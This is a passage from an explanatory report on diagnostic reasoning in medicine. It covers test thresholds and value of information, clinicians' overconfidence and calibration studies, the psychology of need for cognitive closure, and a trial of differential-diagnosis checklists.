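Now suppose the doctor can order a test with a sensitivity of 0.95, meaning that it is positive in 95% of patients who are having a heart attack, and a specificity of 0.90, meaning that it is negative in 90% of those who aren't. At a probability of 10%, admitting the patient without testing has an expected loss of 0.90 × 5, or 4.5. If the doctor admits him only when the test is positive, the expected loss comes from missed heart attacks and needless admissions:

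(0.10 × 0.05 × 100) + (0.90 × 0.10 × 5) = 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95

The test reduces the expected loss by 3.55. This is its value of information, the most money, delay or risk that the result would justify. If the test involves less than that, a doctor who stops without it has stopped too soon.

If the probability before the test is 0.1%, a positive result raises it only to 0.9%, still well below the 4.8% threshold for admission, so the doctor should send the patient home whatever the test shows. The test has no value here, and admitting everyone who tested positive would raise the expected loss from 0.1 to about 0.5.

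| Probability before the test | Best choice without it | After a positive result | After a negative result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Send home | 0.9% | 0.006% | 0 |
| 10% | Admit | 51% | 0.6% | 3.55 |
| 60% | Admit | 93% | 7.7% | 0 |

At 60% the test is also useless, because even a negative result would leave the probability above the threshold. The doctor should admit the patient without testing.

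In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) turned this reasoning into a rule with two cut-offs for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two. In the heart attack example, the cut-offs are about 0.5% and 47% if the test does no harm. If the test does harm worth 1 on the same scale, the range shrinks to 1.6% to 37%.

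In an example from the National Academies, an abnormal result on an exercise test puts the probability of heart disease at 98%, and a normal result puts it at 76%. Many physicians would conclude that the test is not worth doing for diagnosis, since the patient probably has the disease either way.

A doctor who considers one test at a time can stop slightly too soon. For the patient whose probability is 0.1%, two positive results in a row would raise it to 8.3%, enough to justify admission, if the tests don't make the same mistakes. But two positive results are so rare that this plan is worthwhile only if the harm of each test is below about 0.037, less than a hundredth of the harm of a needless admission, so in practice stopping is still right.

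### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

If a doctor sends home 1,000 patients who each have a 0.1% chance of having a heart attack, one of them is probably having a heart attack. Reviewers who saw only that patient's file might call the decision premature closure, but it was right given the information the doctor had. A doctor who sends patients home untested when the chance is 10% stops too soon with every one of them, even though nine out of ten are not having a heart attack.

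By the same rule, doctors could reasonably begin treating the man with suspected vasculitis before ruling out a tumour. Once his scans worsened, a second biopsy could have changed his treatment, so it was worth considering even though he felt well.

The calculation can't help a doctor who has already dropped the right disease from the list. Dropping it amounts to giving it a probability of zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, no later finding can raise them. Every test for that disease will then seem worthless, so premature closure can feel to the doctor just like a justified decision to stop.

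A milder misjudgement can also raise the expected loss. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a heart attack at 0.1% when the findings support 10%. At 0.1%, it makes sense to send the patient home without a test, but the true expected loss is 10 instead of 0.95. The rule is reliable only if the probabilities are, whether they come from a doctor or an AI system.

### Needless tests and overdiagnosis

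Doctors often err in the other direction. For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners. About nine in ten were doctors, and just over half were still in residency. The practitioners read descriptions of typical patients and estimated how likely a disease was before a test and after each possible result. A panel of physicians then worked out the correct ranges from published research.

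| | Before the test: median estimate | Before the test: evidence | After a positive result: median estimate | After a positive result: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

Most of the error came from overestimating the probability of disease before testing, but practitioners also misjudged how much some test results should change their estimates. They treated a positive exercise test as if it multiplied the odds of heart disease by about 21, when the evidence supports a figure between 2 and 2.7.

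These mistakes would affect treatment. The patient in the urinary infection question had bacteria in his urine but none of the usual symptoms, and 71% of the practitioners would have given him antibiotics after a positive culture. This is overdiagnosis, a diagnosis that leads to treatment the patient doesn't need. For the patient with suspected pneumonia, 72.5% would have prescribed antibiotics even after a negative X-ray.

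One of the survey's questions is close to the heart attack example at 0.1%. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but is also positive in 5% of healthy people. Respondents had to estimate how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease. Among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the correct answer is about 2%, but the median response was 95%.

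Many doctors are also confident in such wrong answers. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight problems of this kind to 30 German physicians and 56 psychology and medical students. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each one wrong. Hefter and colleagues scored each answer +1 or −1 and multiplied it by the participant's certainty, from 0 to 4, so a negative average means that confident mistakes outweighed confident correct answers. Physicians averaged −0.55 and students −0.83, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 19 specialists and senior physicians did better than the 11 residents, at −0.15 against −1.24, though both groups were small. All the problems used percentages. People find such problems easier when the same facts appear as counts of patients,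 so doctors may judge real patients better than these scores suggest.

Overtesting and premature closure can occur in the same patient. A doctor who overestimates the chance of one disease may order an unnecessary test for it, believe a false-positive result and stop looking for the actual cause of the symptoms. AHRQ expects such overestimates to lead to missed diagnoses in this way.

### Confidence in easy and hard cases

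Doctors rarely work out probabilities. They are more likely to stop looking when they feel sure enough, so it matters whether their confidence drops when they are more likely to be wrong. In 2013 Meyer, Singh and colleagues, a different group from the one that ran the mannequin experiment, published a test of this in *JAMA Internal Medicine*.

The researchers recruited 118 US general internists from an online community of physicians and gave each four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case unfolded in four stages: history, physical examination, general test results and definitive test results. After each stage, the physicians listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive results, they also said what further help they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion or reference books.

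The physicians correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 for the easier cases and 6.4 for the harder ones. Accuracy fell by about nine-tenths, while confidence fell by about a ninth. More confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests. The physicians asked for more reference materials for the harder cases, which suggests that they noticed some of the difficulty. But *Bold and Wrong*, an article from the US malpractice insurer CRICO, reports that they generally did not seek more tests or consultations for those cases.

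A physician who rated their confidence 6.4 out of 10 may not have expected to be right 64% of the time, so the experiment can't measure overconfidence exactly. Nearly everyone also got the harder cases wrong, which suggests those cases probably contained few signs that they were hard. A doctor with good judgement about ordinary patients could still misjudge them. The small drop in confidence is harder to explain away, because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the scale.

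### Why doctors may be too sure

Berner and Graber (2008) reviewed earlier research in *Overconfidence as a Cause of Diagnostic Error in Medicine* and argued that doctors generally underestimate how likely their diagnoses are to be wrong. They accepted that doctors make most diagnoses quickly and automatically, and that most of these are correct. They attributed the overconfidence partly to doctors themselves and partly to a medical system that reinforces it.

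Missing feedback is one way the system could do this. A patient with a wrong diagnosis may recover anyway, go to another hospital or die without an autopsy. The first doctor may never find out, and may take the silence to mean that the diagnosis was right. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic Error* (2013) lists the need for systematic feedback among the main themes of the journal supplement that carried the review.

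HealthDay's news report on the review, *Doctors Overestimate Ability to Make Right Diagnosis*, also gives the argument that most errors happen when the doctor is not uncertain, because uncertain doctors are more likely to consult a specialist. But a perfectly calibrated doctor could show the same pattern. If the doctor makes 900 diagnoses with 95% confidence and 100 with 70% confidence, 45 of the first group and 30 of the second will be wrong, so 60% of the errors will come with high confidence. To identify overconfidence, researchers have to compare confidence with accuracy across all of a doctor's cases, including the correct diagnoses.

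*Confidence and certainty in medical diagnoses within acute healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, 2026) reviewed 77 studies of doctors', nurses' and students' confidence, 33 of which measured calibration, or how well confidence matched accuracy. The two often didn't match. Some studies found overconfidence, particularly in complex cases, while others found underconfidence, particularly among trainees. More experience did not reliably improve calibration. The review did not grade the quality of the studies, and more than half of the 77 used written cases, so it is better evidence that the mismatch is widespread than of how large it is.

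Doctors' confidence and accuracy seem to have partly different causes. Accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and on how well a doctor gathers and interprets information, while confidence depends more on years of experience and on how much information the doctor has, even if some of it is useless. A prompt to consider a patient's "red flags" raised confidence in simpler cases without improving accuracy.

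*Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Oskamp in which clinicians diagnosed a single patient in several stages, receiving more details at each one. Their confidence rose substantially, but their accuracy improved only modestly. "Keep looking until you feel sure" is therefore a poor rule, because a doctor who follows it may gather information that adds little and then stop, overconfident in the wrong diagnosis.

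Feedback seems to help. Aiyer and colleagues cite two experiments in which feedback during training improved calibration. AHRQ recommends games in which doctors make repeated quick decisions and get immediate feedback, and reports that one of these games produced a lasting improvement in how emergency doctors triaged injured patients. But in their review, Aiyer and colleagues found only five studies that recorded confidence before the final diagnosis, when a doctor has to decide whether to keep looking.

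### Studies in which confidence tracked accuracy

Confidence can be too high overall and still be useful if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones, a property researchers call resolution. A doctor who reports 90% confidence when right and 80% when wrong is overconfident, but can still use the difference to choose which cases to recheck.

Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026) tested both properties in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*. They showed 50 photographs of skin conditions to nearly 70 medical students, dermatology residents and board-certified dermatologists. For each photograph, participants chose one of three diagnoses, gave their confidence as a percentage and said whether they would do nothing, order a test, consult a colleague or treat. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 6.3 percentage points among the dermatologists, 5.5 among the residents and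 14.8 among the students.

To measure resolution, Helm and colleagues used a statistic called gamma. It pairs each of a person's correct answers with each of their wrong ones and compares the confidence in the two:

γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs in which the correct answer had the higher confidence, and D is the number in which the wrong answer did. Leaving out ties, a gamma of 1 means that the correct answer had the higher confidence in every pair, and 0 means that it did in half of them, as expected from guessing. The average was 0.35 for dermatologists, 0.23 for residents and 0.07 for students. A gamma of 0.35 means that the correct answer had the higher confidence in about two-thirds of the pairs.

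Helm and colleagues calculated a similar figure for how closely confidence was related to the choice between doing nothing and taking some action, which was 0.53 for dermatologists, 0.24 for residents and 0.09 for students. Dermatologists therefore relied more on their confidence when deciding what to do, though "taking some action" includes treating the patient as well as looking further.

Ten of the photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Participants missed the cancer and recommended doing nothing in 12% of their judgements on these photographs. Missing a melanoma is far worse than taking an unnecessary skin sample, so by the treatment-threshold argument, a doctor should do nothing only when melanoma is very unlikely. Participants had neither the patient's history nor the magnifying instrument that dermatologists normally use to examine moles, so the rate in a clinic could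 be quite different.

In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues, 2025), 157 dermatologists and residents made 2,445 assessments of magnified images of dark patches on the face. When they only had to distinguish melanoma from everything else, they were right 78.1% of the time if confident and 61.4% if not. When they had to choose among six diagnoses, the figures were 52.8% and 40.2%. Confidence tracked accuracy in both tasks, but confident participants were still wrong nearly half the time in the harder one.

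More experienced participants were more confident but not much more accurate. Those who had used the magnifying instrument for less than a year were confident in 28% of their assessments, compared with 64.5% for those with more than eight years' practice. Their accuracy on the six diagnoses was 47.7% and 49.1%, respectively. A doctor's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they are more accurate than a colleague, even if it helps to identify which of their own answers are more reliable.

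Other studies also have mixed results. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021), internal medicine residents were more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones, by 0.89 standard deviations. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) found that primary care physicians and medical students were less confident about the types of eardrum they diagnosed less accurately, and that the most experienced group was both the most confident and the most accurate. But in *Using clinical cases with diagnostic errors and malpractice claims* (2025), general practitioners and trainees who scored higher were not significantly more confident. That study compared different people in three small groups, so it doesn't show whether each doctor could tell their own good answers from bad ones.

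### Who changes their mind?

A doctor who settles on a diagnosis too soon can still correct it if later evidence changes their mind. Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy*, looked at who does this. They gave four complex written cases to 25 third-year medical students, 25 second-year internal medicine residents and 25 faculty physicians. Participants received the information in rounds. The first four rounds narrowed the possible diagnoses, and findings from the fifth round onwards conflicted with the earlier ones.

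The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. At every level of training, the more accurate participants tended to list more possible diagnoses, ask for more rounds of information and change their leading diagnosis when the evidence contradicted it.

Krupat and colleagues designed the cases so that the early findings conflicted with the later ones, which favoured this behaviour. Most patients' findings do not conflict in this way. If the first impression is usually right, a doctor who readily abandons it will sometimes replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. In a real hospital, gathering more information also takes time and can harm the patient. To find out whether persistence and flexibility help overall, researchers would need to include cases in which the first impression was correct and account for the delay and harm caused by continuing.

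The result also bears on the dispute over missing knowledge. Krupat and colleagues point out that faculty physicians know more than students but were not significantly more accurate, which suggests that general knowledge alone doesn't protect a doctor from a misleading start. With only 25 people in each group, however, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. A longer list of diagnoses may also be a sign of knowledge, since doctors can't list a disease they have never heard of or don't connect with the symptoms. Giving doctors a ready-made list would help show whether considering more diagnoses improves accuracy or whether better-informed doctors just think of more.

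## Why do people want a firm answer?

People want a firm answer because it lets them act, meet a deadline and stop thinking about the question. The social psychologist Arie Kruglanski built a theory on this motive, and his group's experiments mostly support it. In these experiments, people who were hurried or tired tended to judge by what they learned first. It is much less certain that the motive makes doctors misdiagnose patients. Few researchers have measured it in doctors, and the larger studies of practising doctors didn't record whether the diagnoses were right.

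### Any answer or a particular one

Kruglanski (2004) begins *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness* by observing that people can always find out more, but their time is limited, so at some point they must feel sure enough to stop. He calls the motive to reach that point the need for cognitive closure, and defines it as the desire for "any firm answer as compared to confusion and/or ambiguity". His theory is about what makes people stop in practice, whereas the testing and treatment thresholds set the point at which a doctor should stop.

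Wanting any answer differs from wanting a particular one. In Kruglanski's example, a college admissions officer wants to know an applicant's entrance exam score, whether it is high or low, while the applicant's mother wants to hear that it is high. Likewise, a doctor who hoped that a patient had vasculitis rather than a brain tumour would want a particular answer, while a doctor who only wanted the matter settled would accept either. *Motivated Thinking*, a review of research on motives and reasoning, makes the same distinction and adds that people with no favourite answer may still want different things, such as an accurate conclusion or a clear decision. A doctor who has no preference between two diagnoses can therefore still stop investigating too soon.

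Someone who wants any answer can be expected to stop searching early whatever the evidence suggests, while someone who wants a particular answer can be expected to stop early only if the evidence is welcome. Kruglanski describes experiments in which people behaved in the second way. Ditto and Lopez (1992) invented an enzyme deficiency and told some participants that they had it and others that they did not. Those who got the bad news took longer to decide that their test was complete.

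In a later experiment by Ditto and other colleagues, everyone tested positive for the enzyme. Half heard that it protected against a disease of the pancreas, and half that it made the disease more likely. The researchers then said that unusual blood sugar could cause a false result, and told some people this was fairly likely and others that it was unlikely. This made no difference to how accurate people with good news thought the test was, but people with bad news thought it rather inaccurate if they had heard that false results were likely, and accepted it if they had heard they were unlikely. People with bad news therefore examined the result more critically, but didn't simply refuse to believe it.

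### Seizing and freezing

In *Motivated closing of the mind*, Kruglanski and Webster (1996) trace the effects of the need for closure to two tendencies. Urgency is the inclination to reach an answer as soon as possible, which leads people to seize on the first one available. Permanence is the inclination to keep an answer for as long as possible, which leads people to freeze on the one they have. Kruglanski and Webster explain both by assuming that lacking an answer is unpleasant, so people try to end that state quickly and keep it from returning.

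People with a strong need for closure are open to new ideas before they settle on an answer, because any of those ideas might provide one. Afterwards they resist ideas that might undermine it. The doctors in the glioblastoma case did not rush to their diagnosis, so there is little sign of seizing. Their growing certainty afterwards looks more like freezing. But they could have behaved the same way without any strong desire for an answer, just because they misinterpreted the effect of the steroids.

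The need for closure also seems to reduce the number of explanations people think of. Mayseless and Kruglanski (1987) showed participants enlarged photographs of parts of everyday objects, such as a comb or a toothbrush, taken from odd angles. Participants listed as many guesses as they could and then chose the most likely one. To raise the need for closure, the researchers told some participants that clear-cut opinions were associated with intelligence and concentration. These participants listed fewer guesses than those given no such information. Others were told that correct recognition was associated with intelligence, and they listed more. The participants told about clear-cut opinions may have listed fewer guesses partly because they kept some to themselves, having just heard that intelligent people hold such opinions.

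In several experiments, participants were more confident when they were short of time, surrounded by noise or working on a dull task. Kruglanski argues that thinking of fewer possibilities makes people more confident. If so, a hurried doctor could feel more certain than a colleague who has taken longer and knows more about the patient.

People with a strong need for closure also ask less useful questions. Kruglanski and Mayseless (1988) had participants find out whether someone belonged to a given profession, such as architecture. Participants with a strong need for closure preferred to ask about typical features of architects, such as creativity, while those who wanted to avoid closure preferred questions that could distinguish an architect from, say, a painter.

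Suppose 80% of architects and 80% of painters are creative. Learning that someone is creative then doesn't change the odds that they are an architect rather than a painter, because 0.80 / 0.80 is 1. If 90% of architects but only 30% of painters are good at mathematics, learning that the person is good at mathematics triples those odds. A doctor who suspects an embolism and asks only about breathlessness makes the same mistake as someone who asks only about creativity, because a heart attack can also cause breathlessness.

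### What raises and lowers the need

In Kruglanski's theory, the need for closure rises with the benefits of having an answer and the drawbacks of lacking one. Time pressure raises it because people must decide before a deadline. Noise, fatigue, alcohol and boredom raise it because they make further thought unpleasant, and an answer lets people stop thinking. It also rises when other people admire decisiveness, or when the situation demands a judgement. An emergency doctor near the end of a night shift faces several of these conditions at once.

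The need for a firm answer falls when people enjoy a problem for its own sake, have to account for their judgement or fear a serious mistake. They may not notice these influences. Kruglanski says people may feel that they considered just the right amount of information, whether they stopped early or late.

Kruglanski expects fear of being wrong to make people embrace an answer more readily, rather than keep their minds open, when the answer comes from a source they trust completely. A junior doctor who is afraid of making a mistake might therefore accept a senior colleague's diagnosis.

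In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) tested how time pressure and fear of error affect three apparently unrelated habits: giving early information too much weight, relying on ethnic stereotypes, and anchoring on a starting figure in numerical estimates. They ran three experiments with 200 high-school students and 144 trainee teachers. They proposed that all three habits occur because people stop noticing alternatives and conflicting evidence. If so, time pressure should strengthen them, and fear of having one's judgement evaluated should weaken them. They also expected time pressure to matter more when this fear was high, presumably because people with nothing to fear settle early even when they have plenty of time.

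Psychologists call the first of these habits the primacy effect, in which early information influences a judgement more than later information. For example, people may form a favourable impression of someone if a description lists good qualities before bad ones, but an unfavourable impression if it lists the same qualities in reverse. In an experiment, the effect was stronger when participants were under time pressure and weaker when they expected to be held accountable for their judgements.

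Primacy experiments avoid Norman's objection that a misleading finding is still evidence, because every participant gets the same evidence and only the order differs. The primacy effect is harder to find with medical cases. Al Essa and colleagues told their students to hurry, which should have raised their need for closure, yet an early distracting finding didn't lower accuracy significantly more than a late one.

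*On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired* (Webster, Richter and Kruglanski, 1996) found that students who had just sat a long final examination showed a larger primacy effect than students who weren't tired. The difference disappeared when the students were accountable for their impressions.

Because accountability helped, it seems more likely that the tired students could use the later facts but needed a reason to make the effort. If fatigue had left them unable to take in those facts, they could have shown a primacy effect without any desire for an answer. But having to justify an opinion doesn't make anyone less tired, so in that case accountability should not have helped.

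### How well the effects replicate

The primacy effect has appeared repeatedly under conditions meant to raise the need for closure. In *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (1985), Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen confirmed their predictions in three more experiments. They varied time pressure, fear of evaluation, and how much a mistaken judgement would harm the person being judged. Kruglanski also cites studies that raised the need by asking participants for an overall impression, and one that measured it with a questionnaire. The questionnaire result is useful because lack of time can't easily explain it.

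But Kruglanski co-authored every replication he lists for the primacy effect. His group obtained the effect in several ways, which is weaker evidence than the same result from researchers with no stake in the theory.

Researchers outside his group have found related effects. Houghton and Kardes (1998) asked participants to estimate the market shares of several companies, then told them that one company was changing its strategy. Market shares must add up to 100%, so anyone who raises one company's share has to lower the others. People with a high need for closure were worse at adjusting the other companies' shares. A doctor would make the same mistake by deciding that a tumour was more likely without making vasculitis any less likely.

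A strong need for closure usually leads people to process information faster and more simply, but *When the Need for Closure Promotes Complex Cognition*, by Strojny, Kossowska and Strojny, reviews research suggesting that this relationship can reverse in some circumstances. One possible reason is that when no answer is available, working harder may be the quickest way to end the uncertainty.

### Measuring the need with a questionnaire

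Some people want firm answers more than others do, whatever the situation. *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (Webster and Kruglanski, 1994) introduced a scale to measure this. Participants see it under the neutral title *Attitude, Belief and Experience Survey* and rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The scale has 42 scored items in five groups.

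| Aspect | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for order | 10 | "I enjoy having a clear and structured mode of life." |
| Preference for predictability | 8 | "I dislike unpredictable situations." |
| Decisiveness | 7 | "I usually make important decisions quickly and confidently." |
| Discomfort with ambiguity | 9 | "I don't like situations that are uncertain." |
| Closed-mindedness | 8 | "I do not usually consult many different options before forming my own view." |

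Researchers reverse the ratings of 16 items, such as "I would describe myself as indecisive", and then add up the ratings, so scores run from 42 to 252. They use five further items to identify people who are trying to look good, for example by claiming never to have been late for work. The scoring instructions recommend comparing the top quarter of scorers with the bottom quarter, which leaves out the middle half and makes differences look larger than they would across everyone.

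Adding the items together makes sense only if they measure the same thing, and Neuberg, Judice and West (1997) argued that they don't. Roets and Van Hiel recount the dispute in *Item selection and validation of a brief, 15-item version*. Neuberg and his colleagues found that the decisiveness items formed a separate factor, unrelated to the other four groups, and suggested that decisiveness reflected seizing and the rest reflected freezing. Kruglanski and four colleagues defended the scale in a reply, accusing the critics in its title of "psychometric nay-saying". But *The Need for Cognitive Closure Scale* (2002) also supported two broad factors over one, based on samples of 340 Poles, 623 Flemish Belgians and 429 Koreans.

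Roets and Van Hiel explained the split differently. They argued that the decisiveness items measured how easily people reach decisions, rather than how much they want to. Someone who is desperate for an answer but can never choose would agree with "I tend to struggle with most decisions", and the scoring would count this as a sign of a low need for closure.

*Separating ability from need* (2007) replaced the seven decisiveness items in the Need for Closure Scale with six new ones about wanting quick and unambiguous answers. The new items predicted seizing even after controlling for people's ability to decide, while the old ones did not. The revised 41-item scale behaved as a measure of a single need, and Kruglanski and his colleagues later called it an improved version.

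The shorter scale takes three items from each group. Roets and Van Hiel chose them using answers from 1,584 people. Scores on the short and full versions were related to other traits, such as authoritarianism, in almost the same way. Among 93 people who completed the questionnaire twice, a month apart, scores correlated at 0.87 for the full version and 0.79 for the short one (1 would be perfect agreement). So the scale measures something fairly stable, but neither version was designed to give separate scores for seizing and freezing. This is a drawback in medicine because a doctor who settles on a diagnosis too quickly and one who won't give it up may need different help.

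### Doctors who dislike uncertainty

Medical researchers study tolerance of ambiguity or uncertainty more often than the need for closure. This tolerance is how well people cope with situations that are unclear or whose outcome they can't know. The two concepts overlap, but a doctor can dislike uncertainty and still put up with it.

Raglan, Babush, Kruglanski and colleagues (2014), in *Need to know*, surveyed US obstetrician-gynaecologists, 252 of whom completed a 14-item version of the need for closure scale. Doctors with a higher need for closure said they asked less often about nine of 14 topics at routine check-ups, including alcohol, smoking, domestic violence and mental health. Nine is far more than expected by chance, but the relationships were weak. Even for domestic violence, where the link was strongest, the need for closure accounted for less than 5% of the variation between doctors.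 The need for closure also had no relationship with the total number of health topics they covered.

Raglan and colleagues had also expected these doctors to consult fewer sources before prescribing a new drug, but the doctors consulted slightly more. The researchers suggest that such doctors look for less information where they feel expert and more where a change makes them uncomfortable. This explanation came after the results, so it needs a separate test. The survey also relied on doctors' accounts of their own behavior and didn't ask them to diagnose anyone.

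Studies conflict on whether doctors who are less tolerant of uncertainty order more tests. *Association of Self-reported Primary Care Physician Tolerance for Uncertainty* (Begin, Hidrue and colleagues, 2022) compared survey answers from 217 primary care doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital with billing records for about 117,600 patients. The survey measured tolerance with one statement, "I find the uncertainty involved in patient care disconcerting". The 62 doctors who agreed ordered a complete blood count for 25.0% of their patients and a thyroid test for 17.6%, compared with 34.7% and 26.0% for the 96 who disagreed. After adjustment for differences between their patients, the less tolerant doctors had about one-third lower odds of ordering either test. There was no significant difference for cholesterol tests or expensive scans.

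Begin and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors who can't bear uncertainty suppress it and settle on a diagnosis too early. But their records don't show which tests the patients needed, so the tests these doctors didn't order may have been worthless. The doctors who were less tolerant of uncertainty also had younger patients, who usually need fewer blood tests. Begin and colleagues say they adjusted for age, but the notes to their results don't list it among the adjustments for test ordering.

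Other research links intolerance of uncertainty to more testing. Raglan and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which doctors who tolerated uncertainty poorly were more likely to call women back for further tests after a mammogram. The review *Why clinicians overtest* found 24 articles that gave intolerance of uncertainty or aversion to risk as a reason for unnecessary tests. In one, more than half of 1,029 emergency physicians were so uncomfortable with uncertainty that they were in effect testing at probabilities of disease well below the threshold the evidence supported.

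Kruglanski's theory could fit both results. A doctor with a strong need for closure might order many tests while looking for a diagnosis and very few after settling on one. But because the theory fits either result, neither gives it much support. To test it properly, researchers would have to record when each doctor settled on a diagnosis and compare the number of tests ordered before and after.

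Very little of this research measures whether clinicians were right. One study that did, *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies*, gave 127 physiotherapists three simulated patients with low back pain. For the easy case, 87.4% chose the treatment that experts recommended, and those who tolerated uncertainty poorly or asked for more test results made worse choices. The study tested the choice of treatment rather than diagnosis, and the worse choices seem to have come with seeking too much information rather than too little.

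*Effects of Dispositional Need for Closure and Training on Medical Decision Making* (Roets, Raman and colleagues, 2014) provides the evidence closest to premature closure. According to Raglan and colleagues, it found that less experienced medical trainees with a high need for closure were more likely to freeze when making diagnostic decisions, and that the effect declined with experience. Raglan and colleagues themselves found that need for closure was no lower in doctors with more years in practice. Experience may therefore weaken the influence of the need without reducing it, which would fit the view that knowledge protects doctors from misleading cues. But trainees who freeze more often aren't necessarily wrong more often.

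The evidence linking the need for closure to diagnostic error is therefore thin. Several studies of this need in medicine examined other outcomes. *Ambiguity and uncertainty tolerance, need for cognition, and their association with stress* looked at stress among Italian physicians, and Gärtner, Jebram and Harendza (2024), in *Personality traits predict the need for cognitive closure*, looked at medical students' personalities. No study described here measured doctors' need for closure, gave them all the same cases and then compared how early they settled on a diagnosis with how often they were right.

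Some medical educators have nevertheless proposed testing medical school applicants for tolerance of ambiguity or need for closure. *Need for cognitive closure, tolerance for ambiguity, and perfectionism*, a study of such applicants, warns against rejecting people for a high need for closure alone, because they may have abilities that certain specialties require. Raglan and colleagues likewise suggest that the trait could help when a doctor must recognise an emergency and act at once.

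## Do lists of possible diagnoses prevent errors?

A list of possible diagnoses can prevent an error when a doctor has overlooked the right disease and the list includes it. In an experiment with medical students, such lists raised accuracy by about half. Doctors treating real patients seem to gain much less. In two randomised trials, doctors who used lists did not do significantly better than those who worked as usual. In one trial, reading the list corrected one diagnosis among 53 patients.

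### Three kinds of checklist

Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011), in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, proposed that doctors use checklists when making diagnoses. They argued that in most diagnostic errors, the doctor never considered the right disease. Pilots began using checklists routinely after a Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because its pilot had forgotten to release a set of locks. Operating theatres and intensive care units adopted them decades later.

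They described three kinds of checklist. A general checklist applies to every patient and includes items such as taking the history oneself instead of relying on a colleague's, pausing before settling on a diagnosis, and arranging follow-up. A differential-diagnosis checklist lists the possible causes of one symptom. A cognitive forcing checklist applies to one disease or injury, and lists possible diagnoses, steps the doctor must take, and mistakes to avoid. For an injured ankle, the steps include checking for a cold or tingling foot, and the mistakes include missing a torn Achilles tendon. "Forcing" means the doctor can't finish without completing the step, as some cash machines release the money only after the customer has removed the card.

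Ely, a family physician at the University of Iowa, wrote differential-diagnosis checklists for 46 complaints and revised them over two years in his own clinic. He ordered the causes roughly by how common they are in primary care, although he had little data to guide him. *Preventing Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care* (Ely and Graber, 2016) includes the checklist for breathlessness, which is reworded below in plainer language. Asterisks mark diagnoses that doctors commonly miss.

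| Place on the list | Possible causes of breathlessness |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | Asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease; fever; poor fitness; pneumonia*; pregnancy; bronchitis; panic attack or other psychiatric cause*; heart failure*; pulmonary embolism*; heart attack* |
| 11–20 | Collapsed lung; disease of the heart muscle; shock; anaemia*; tumour*; fluid around the lungs; heart valve disease; high blood pressure in the lungs; scarring of the lungs; excess acid in the blood |
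| 21–31 | Drugs such as aspirin; abnormal heart rhythm; swollen abdomen or obesity; fluid pressing on the heart; blocked upper airway; myasthenia gravis; neuroleptic malignant syndrome; overactive thyroid; inhaled object; raised pressure in the skull; Wegener granulomatosis |

Heart failure, pulmonary embolism and heart attack are on consecutive lines of this list. A doctor who had read "heart failure" in the nurse's note would find embolism on the next line, and the students who wrongly suspected embolism because of the mannequin would have found heart attack just below it.

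Ely used the list with a 90-year-old woman who had lung disease, heart disease and ovarian cancer. She had come to the clinic four days earlier with breathlessness, which doctors attributed to her lung disease. When she returned, a junior doctor gave her inhaled medicine and her wheezing cleared, but she was still short of breath. Ely and the junior doctor went through the list and ordered a blood test for clots, and a scan then showed pulmonary embolism. Ely and colleagues warn against giving this case too much weight, because in many other cases reading the lists changed nothing or led to further tests that came back negative.

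### Fourteen doctors and 100 patients

Ely then tested the lists in a randomised trial, run in Iowa from 2010 to 2013 and published in 2015. It involved 14 doctors and 100 patients in an emergency department and a same-day clinic. The investigators randomised the doctors rather than the patients, because a doctor who had read a list for one patient might remember it when seeing the next. Seven doctors used the lists and seven worked as usual.

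All the doctors took a history and examined the patient as usual, then reported their diagnosis and any alternatives. Those in the checklist group next read aloud the card for the patient's main symptom, usually with the patient listening, and said whether they wanted to change anything. The cards listed an average of 22 diagnoses and took 80 seconds to read. A month later, Ely went through the patients' records and phoned those whose outcome was still unclear. The investigators counted an error if the later diagnosis differed from the first in a way that would probably have changed the patient's care.

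The researchers found 17 errors. The average error rate was 11.2% among doctors who used the lists and 17.8% among those who didn't. If the lists had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large almost half the time (p = 0.46).

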